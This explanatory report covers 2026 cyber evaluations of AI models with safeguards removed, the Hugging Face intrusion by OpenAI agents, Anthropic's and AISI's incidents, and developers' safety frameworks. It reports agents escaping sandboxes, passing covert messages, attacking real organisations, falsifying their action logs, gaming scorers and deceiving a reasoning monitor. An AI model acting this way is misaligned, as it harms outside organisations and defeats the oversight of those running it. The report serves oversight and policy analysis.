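# Cyber Evaluations of AI Models Run with Reduced Safeguards: Reporting, Auditing and Current Rules

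## What is a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards, and why is it run?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before they release a model, and security firms and government bodies run them too. In a reduced-safeguard evaluation, the tester removes or weakens some of the protections that apply to ordinary customers, so that the result shows the model's underlying capability. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing such a test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Since then, how these tests are run has been a public policy issue as well as an engineering one.

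### How a test works

The model acts as an agent, using tools such as a command line to work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The tester places it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from real systems, and gives it a target there. The usual proof of success is a "flag". AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in the simulated environment, which the model has to find by offensive means such as exploiting a vulnerability. Each task also has a scope, which limits what the agent may attack and how.

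*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind the July intrusion, follows this design. It contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the agent receives the flawed program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to turn that input into an attack that makes a running copy of the program execute code with privileges an outsider should not have. The flag is stored where only code with those privileges can read it.

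An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag and a second agent, after reading the whole record of the attempt, judges that it used the flaw it was given and not some other way in. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, captured 210 flags but scored 120 successes, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 but scored 157. Setting the objective evidently did not determine the route the agents took, and Wang and colleagues count the extra captures as a sign of capability in its own right, since the agents had found vulnerabilities that nobody had pointed out to them.

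### Which safeguards testers remove

A customer of a frontier model meets several safeguards at once, and "reduced" can refer to any of them.

| Safeguard | What it does | In capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests because of its training | Remained in ExploitGym; absent from "helpful-only" model variants |
| Classifiers | Separate models read requests or outputs and block dangerous ones | Testers commonly switch them off |
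| System instructions | Standing text tells the model to stay within bounds | OpenAI used short, generic text in research tests |
| Action review | Another model checks risky commands before they run | Absent from OpenAI's July tests |
| Monitoring | Software and staff watch activity for signs of trouble | Meant to stay on |
| Containment | The sandbox and network limits keep the agent away from real systems | Meant to stay on, though some testers allow internet access |

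Classifiers are the safeguard usually removed. Wang and colleagues worked under access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch them off for approved security researchers. These programmes leave trained refusals in place, which lowered some scores because GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. To remove the refusals as well, a developer needs a helpful-only variant, a version of the model without the usual safety restrictions. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used such a variant of Mythos Preview in a virology trial.

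According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the models in its July tests ran without the classifiers and also without the system instructions and automatic action review used in its products. Without these safeguards, the safety of the exercise depends mainly on containment and on someone noticing when containment fails.

### Why they remove them

Refusals hide what a model can do. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by turning OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, which had built 120 working exploits without them. With the filters on, it built none. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and the rest while it was still exploring. A developer who had tested only the filtered version would have learned that the filters work, but almost nothing about what the model can do without them.

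A model's capabilities without safeguards matter because other people may get past the safeguards. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not have to run the developer's classifiers and can train the refusals away. A jailbreaker, a user who finds wording that gets past the safeguards, reaches some of the same capability without stealing anything. Safeguards also change between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of two models after their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. Knowing what the unprotected model can do helps a developer judge how much harm weaker safeguards would allow.

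A score measured without safeguards is still not a forecast of harm, and it can be too low or too high. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one two-hour attempt, which may have made the scores too low. When they pooled the results of all models and added some six-hour runs, the number of solved tasks rose to 239. The scores may also overstate what an attacker could do, because common protections on the target software were switched off in the main ExploitGym runs. With those protections restored, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21 and Mythos Preview's from 157 to 45.

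In December 2026 AISI published results from a later test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, with safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team responded to the attack, one set of Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while cautioning that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.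 That seems the right way to use such a result, which helps defenders know what to prepare for but is much weaker evidence of what a paying customer could currently do with the product.

### From a score to a release decision

Developers compare results like these with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their published safety frameworks call for stronger protection. The highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can reach this level by finding unknown vulnerabilities in hardened systems and building working exploits for them on its own.

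OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of tool-use sessions, and further controls to detect unauthorised behaviour. It then released the model, and later GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released, but under different conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide.

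The test without safeguards comes early in that cycle because it indicates how strong the safeguards have to be. A separate test, which must be run with the safeguards on, measures whether they are strong enough. If the first test underestimates the model's capabilities, the developer will build safeguards for a weaker model than the one it has.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Testers also turn classifiers off to study things other than capability. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether pre-release GPT-6 Astra would stay inside the limits of a hacking exercise. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios, each of which placed the tested model partway through a difficult challenge. In most of them, the model started with a summary of earlier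 attempts, all of which had failed. The instructions named the networks that were in scope, and internet access appeared to be on by accident.

Other AI models simulated the response to every command, so the agent could not reach any outside system. The team ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run, and recorded how far the agent went towards an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on.

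GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, did so in none. These percentages cover only the most severe stage. Other runs stopped after creating a fake identity, some because the budget ran out, so Souly and colleagues treat the figures as a lower bound for this set of scenarios.

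Ambiguous instructions explain part of the result. The team took the ten scenarios with the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without the added sentence, the model sent at least one request for permission in 82% of runs of these scenarios. Each request received the same automated reply, an instruction to proceed on its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the model treated that as approval.

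The main doubt is whether the model would have behaved the same way outside a simulation. In its written reasoning, it often mentioned signs that the environment was artificial, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues cannot say how much of the increase over older models is due to this. But they point out that the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of the "errors" it cited as proof of a simulation did not exist. They expect that OpenAI's classifiers would have blocked much of the behaviour, so the 29% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The figure is more relevant to cyber evaluations, where the classifiers are deliberately turned off.

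### Four settings in which safeguards are reduced

Laws and company policies attach different duties to a model depending on what people are doing with it.

In training, an agent attempts tasks much like those in an evaluation, but the developer uses its score to update the model, which makes the behaviour that earned the score more likely. OpenAI found one case in which an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden reference answer, which reinforced the cheating. In an internal evaluation, the developer uses the score only to measure the model's performance. The developer's staff run the evaluation in their own sandbox, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym in July.

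When a contractor or a government body runs the evaluation, it shares responsibility with the developer. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on three sets of offensive tasks and found a success rate of 63% on the easy problems in one set, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable developers' classifiers. It also sets its own test conditions, which a rule addressed only to developers would not cover. OpenAI writes that in a test in the summer of 2026, AISI wrote the limits into the task prompt and turned on live internet access so that the agents could work much as a human attacker would.

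The remaining setting is internal use for work, where the developer's employees, or agents acting for them, use the model to write code or do research, sometimes long before the public hears of it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it. The danger differs from that of a test because a model used for work may have legitimate access to training systems, security controls and the company's code. Whether an evaluation also counts as internal use depends on the definition. Delaney and colleagues define "internal use" to include unreleased models in general, as well as released models that run with fewer safety filters inside the company. That definition is broad enough to include evaluations, but a law with a narrower one might leave them out.

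### Reporting, evaluation, audit and investigation

Proposals for outside oversight of these tests often fail to distinguish between activities that produce different kinds of knowledge. Reporting means the developer itself informs a regulator or the public. Delaney and colleagues separate periodic risk reports, which describe safeguards and remaining dangers, from incident reports, which follow a particular event. Both depend on what the developer has noticed and how candidly it reports that.

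In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests the model, as AISI did with Astra. This can correct a developer's view of its own product, but even an excellent test of the model may reveal nothing about whether the developer's sandbox can contain it or whether anyone reads the alerts.

Those are matters for an audit, an independent check of a developer's conduct and controls against a stated standard. The distinction matters in practice because six technology companies promised, in a voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. NPR, which reports the pledge, also describes a standard called AEF-1 that several evaluation organisations have adopted. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work and their conflicts of interest, so it offers little help to an auditor who needs a standard for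 judging a developer's containment.

An incident investigation works backwards from a known failure. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the models had behaved. Such a review can examine one event in depth, but it cannot begin until somebody has detected the failure and decided to give investigators access.

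## What went wrong in the evaluations disclosed in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, models in cyber evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. In a test at AISI, an agent tried to get outsiders to run malicious code. In every case, the testers had removed some of the usual safeguards, but the models reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them, Anthropic's found a connection that nobody knew was open, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose.

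### Warning signs at OpenAI

The earliest signs came from training runs on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages, one of the few tools it had. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note on the same server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server.

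By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research workload used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the intrusion.

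The next signal reached the staff responsible for responding. On 26 June agents working on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark gained administrator rights over the package server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice.

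The run continued for another week, until heavy agent activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. While investigating the outage on 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed, almost six weeks after the internal team had seen it in use.

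OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July with the same models. It had rebuilt the server but had not dealt with the behaviour that had compromised it. The model that later led the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were online again, and by that afternoon they had found a new way to leave each other messages.

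### The intrusion and its discovery

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

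Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They went from one compromised server to control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found that they had also broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

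The attack ended in two stages, neither of which resulted from a decision by OpenAI. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to ITPro, it warned that the intruder had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and several days of speculation about an "external AI agent" followed. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

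On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about another ExploitGym run, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff searched the files left behind by those agents and earlier ones, and found Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own breach. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the breach and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

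OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the connection, but that was 23 days after the alert of 27 June. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion, cut it off and announced it without knowing who was behind it.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Tasks that the agents could not solve seem to have triggered much of this behaviour. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could not solve a task by permitted means kept looking for other ways, and the longer it worked, the more likely it was to find the board.

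A task may be possible even if no model has solved it. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that the given flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40% of the tasks, which is more than the share that no model has solved. This may be because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the agent had submitted the right flag. An agent that got the flag another way would then have received credit for a task that could not be solved as intended.

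OpenAI and its outside reviewers disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report stresses that the agents tried to cheat by finding the answers. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published by Redwood Research, reports that the agents found a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

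The agents went to Hugging Face to look for records from other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its second check, on how each flag was captured, to disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many of the agents had already decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution. It also rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and it expects that those agents made errors that remain in the analysis. The two aims may also have overlapped, because OpenAI reports that agents were asking each other for evaluation material hosted on Hugging Face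 as early as 8 July.

The disagreement matters for anyone who relies on the records of such a test. If agents are only trying to get answers, a developer can remove broken tasks and keep solutions out of reach. If they are trying to deceive the scorer, they may also tamper with the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which an agent had made the record of its actions differ from what it had done. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. METR describes the cases it found as small, obvious trials meant only to fool the automated scorer, but it cannot rule out subtler ones that it missed.

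OpenAI also traces part of the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often, and some were rewarded when this produced the right result. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended) as of security. METR did not test whether the behaviour originated in training, because that was outside the scope of its investigation.

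### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that models had been online. It examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

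All three took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and neither knew. Claude had to find a flag inside a fictional company's network, but the instructions did not limit where it could look.

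The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the systems were real, but it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

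Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not looked.

Anthropic's initial count missed one incident because its review had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as serious.

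Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. In a longer assessment published in September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real.

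The clearest evidence for this comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. It then mentioned this possibility more often, but its behaviour hardly changed. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live public system stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

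The same method cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July, that the internal research model had stopped on its own. Anthropic had taken this as a sign that newer models might behave better, but when researchers restarted the model from earlier in the run, it continued the attack in most cases. These experiments replay only part of each run and use other models to grade the outcome, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the differences between conditions. The results are still enough to show that the misconfiguration was not the only problem.

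The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as four separate model failures, because one contractor had built all four evaluations. It refers to the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". The shared contractor matters for oversight because one mistake there can affect several developers at once, and a review of any single developer would show only part of the problem. But it cannot explain why models kept attacking after finding evidence that their targets were real.

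### AISI's live internet test

AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Between 25 and 28 July, seven models made 122 attempts at its cyber challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of these attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

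In the most serious incident, an agent tried to pressure a software project's code reviewers and their AI coding tools into running malicious code. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that when someone questioned the agent's actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

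General monitoring of network traffic revealed the activity on 28 July. AISI began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports, and published its account on 4 August. The activity had begun three days before anyone at AISI noticed it, so harm was avoided partly because the maintainer was careful.

Accounts differ on what the agents had been told. AISI acknowledged that they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI said that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. Both could be true if the prompt restricted what the agents could use the internet for without listing forbidden acts. AISI also said that its own design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned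 incident’ during cyber testing*.

### Comparing the cases

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, three incidents from April onwards | Anthropic, January incident | AISI, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic, with the same contractor | AISI |
| Whose infrastructure | OpenAI's | Environment built by Irregular | Environment built by the same contractor | AISI's |
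| Safeguards off | Classifiers, product instructions, action review | Classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring | Cyber safeguards used in released models | Some of the developers' cyber safeguards |
| Internet access intended | No | No | No | Yes |
| How the models got online | Broke out of containment | Connection left open by mistake | Connection left open by mistake | Tester provided access |
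| Who detected the failure | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | AISI, through network monitoring |
| Time from detection to notification and publication | 1 day and 2 days after the alert of 19 July | 3 days and 6 days | Found in August; published in September, with affected parties notified | Published after 7 days |

Because the last row counts from discovery, it makes testers that were slow to notice an incident look quicker to publish. The time from the start of the unauthorised activity to publication was 13 days at OpenAI (whose agents got back onto the internet on 8 July), 10 days at AISI, about three months for the earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, and roughly eight months for the one from January. A deadline that runs only from discovery would therefore have done little to shorten the longest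 delays.

The row on how models got online suggests different remedies. OpenAI's barrier failed against agents that could find unknown flaws in it, so OpenAI needed more than one barrier and a quick response when one failed. Anthropic and Irregular thought they had a barrier but did not, and checking the connection before the test could have revealed this. AISI chose not to use a barrier and relied on instructions and live supervision for safety.

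### How far reduced safeguards explain the failures

The missing safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the agents once they were online. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual product setup and instructions cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the research tests. Its action review system would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it examined. METR did not test the classifiers but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

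They do not explain how OpenAI's agents got out, which depended on flaws in a shared server, or why staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. They also do not explain where the tendency came from, since it first appeared during training, in tasks involving a spreadsheet and a search for a scientific data file.

The open connection was the decisive failure in Anthropic's incidents. The company believes none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment, even with the same safeguards off. It also found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's firm statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

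AISI's case is less clear because two protections were missing at once. The internet was on and some filters were off, and the published results do not separate the effects. A classifier might well have stopped an agent from writing malicious code, but it is less obvious that one designed to recognise hacking would have stopped an agent from trying to persuade a maintainer.

Switching off safeguards made these incidents possible but was not enough to cause them, since most tests with reduced safeguards pass without one. AISI recorded no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's figure is six runs in 141,006. The two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic's total includes runs in which a model could have gone online and did not.

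Clearer instructions are an appealing remedy because they largely preserve the measurement of capability. Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In its own experiments, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier, which suggests that the effect can fade quickly. OpenAI's agents were clearly told from the start that only the specified flaw counted and that any other approach would fail, yet many of them spent days trying to get around that rule.

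## What do developers' own safety frameworks require of such tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published rules for managing dangerous capabilities before their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), such frameworks share a structure in which the developer names the gravest risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards when it has. Every member of the Forum, an industry body, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Twelve developers, including Meta and xAI, had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks are the most relevant to the 2026 intrusions because those companies' own tests led to them.

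OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of which is dated 15 April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published the latter on 28 May 2026, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, took effect on 8 July 2026.

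| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company test cyber capability with safeguards reduced? | Yes, as regards trained refusals | It must test, but the text does not specify which safeguards to remove | No cyber threshold; a separate compliance framework covers cyber offence |
| What containment must the test have? | Isolation and network controls for models at the "High" level; sandboxing appears as an example | Sandboxing, with restricted outgoing traffic "by default" | No rule for test environments |
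| Who approves the test? | No named approver; an advisory group reviews the results | No named approver | No named approver; two executives approve the resulting risk reports |
| Is outside review compulsory? | Optional for models, compulsory for security controls at the "High" level | Optional for models; outside firms audit security | Compulsory in defined cases, otherwise "as appropriate" |
| Must the company report failures? | Staff can report breaches of the framework internally | To authorities where the law requires it | To the board, for proven breaches of the policy that pose a material safety risk |

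### Testing the unprotected model

OpenAI comes close to requiring reduced-safeguard evaluations. Before a covered deployment, it commits to testing a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using the model's most capable settings and the best supporting software available. The test is meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by repeating capability tests on the protected model, which it called a "flawed approach".

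This provision concerns refusals and does not mention action review or monitoring, so OpenAI could probably have kept both in its July tests without breaching its own framework. An action reviewer that blocked only attacks on systems outside the exercise would have had little effect on a legitimate score.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None concerns hacking, so the policy does not require the kind of test that went wrong in 2026. Anthropic's rules on cyber offence, including tiers for evaluating cyber capability, are in its less well-known Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's transparency law.

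### What the frameworks require of containment

Anthropic's policy regulates the model but not the test, while OpenAI's two documents cover both, at least in part. The clearest example is in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI states, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing network traffic.

The clause appears under insider threats, in a list of measures to protect assets such as unreleased model weights. Its main purpose appears to be stopping people from taking the model out, although the same barrier also keeps a model from attacking outsiders. The words "by default" permit exceptions. OpenAI explains in its incident report that it set network rules for each workload based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Some tasks ran without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or software packages. The July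 tests ran in a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic, so they may well have complied with the clause and still failed.

The Preparedness Framework sets further requirements for models at the "High" cyber level, meaning those that could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI must isolate workloads, segment networks, have incident staff on duty around the clock and limit access to what each job needs. The shared credential that OpenAI gave its research agents is hard to reconcile with the limit on access, if that limit applies to agents as well as employees.

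OpenAI also lists protections, such as limits on internet access and credentials, against a model that acts harmfully on its own. Another is a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to get past a deliberately easier版 copy of the company's security controls. If it succeeded, staff would be warned before the model could defeat the real controls. OpenAI presents these measures as examples and does not commit to using any particular one.

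OpenAI requires protections of this kind for High cyber capability before "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase it does not define. The July tests used tens of thousands of agents, which would be large-scale by most standards, but a company could reasonably say that an evaluation is not a deployment. On that reading, the requirement did not apply to the tests. OpenAI had already warned in the same document that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk.

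Anthropic discusses internal compartmentalisation and monitoring, but mainly as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plans include collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. That could help it notice failures sooner. Anthropic already had the transcripts of its own incidents, but it found the intrusions only when it searched those transcripts months later. The policy contains no instruction for staff to check that a test is offline, whether the environment belongs to Anthropic or to a contractor.

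### How a threshold can miss the test that measures it

When a developer first tests a new model, nobody knows which capability threshold it has reached, so a result that calls for strict containment comes only after the test has run. If the model is stronger than expected, its containment during the test may have been too weak.

OpenAI partly closes this gap. It promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires some security controls while a High model is still in development. If a model is forecast to reach the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. Its thresholds therefore also apply to models that aren't finished.

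The rule for Critical models is also the strictest in the framework. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contains no such standard, though OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It placed the model at that level the following month and released it with additional controls. Because OpenAI writes the standard itself, it also decides how demanding the requirement to halt is.

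OpenAI's frameworks are also unclear about which models they cover. The Preparedness Framework covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only internally if they represent a substantial increase in capability. OpenAI's advisory group decides doubtful cases. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and neither framework clearly includes or excludes such a model.

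Anthropic's rules require it to cover an unreleased model in a Risk Report, its periodic public assessment, if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of earlier models. Cyber capability alone does not trigger this requirement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added an earlier stage. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this stage as a trigger for assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An earlier trigger reduces the risk of discovering a model's capabilities too late, but better protection against theft does not by itself contain an agent during a test.

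### Who makes the decisions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal committee that reviews test results, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and recommends what to do next. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

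All of this happens after a test has produced results. Neither the advisory group nor the committee has to approve an evaluation before it begins. A fast-track procedure for urgent risks speeds up only the group's handling of a report, and someone first has to recognise the danger. In June 2026, on-call staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue, and the framework gives them no criteria for making that decision.

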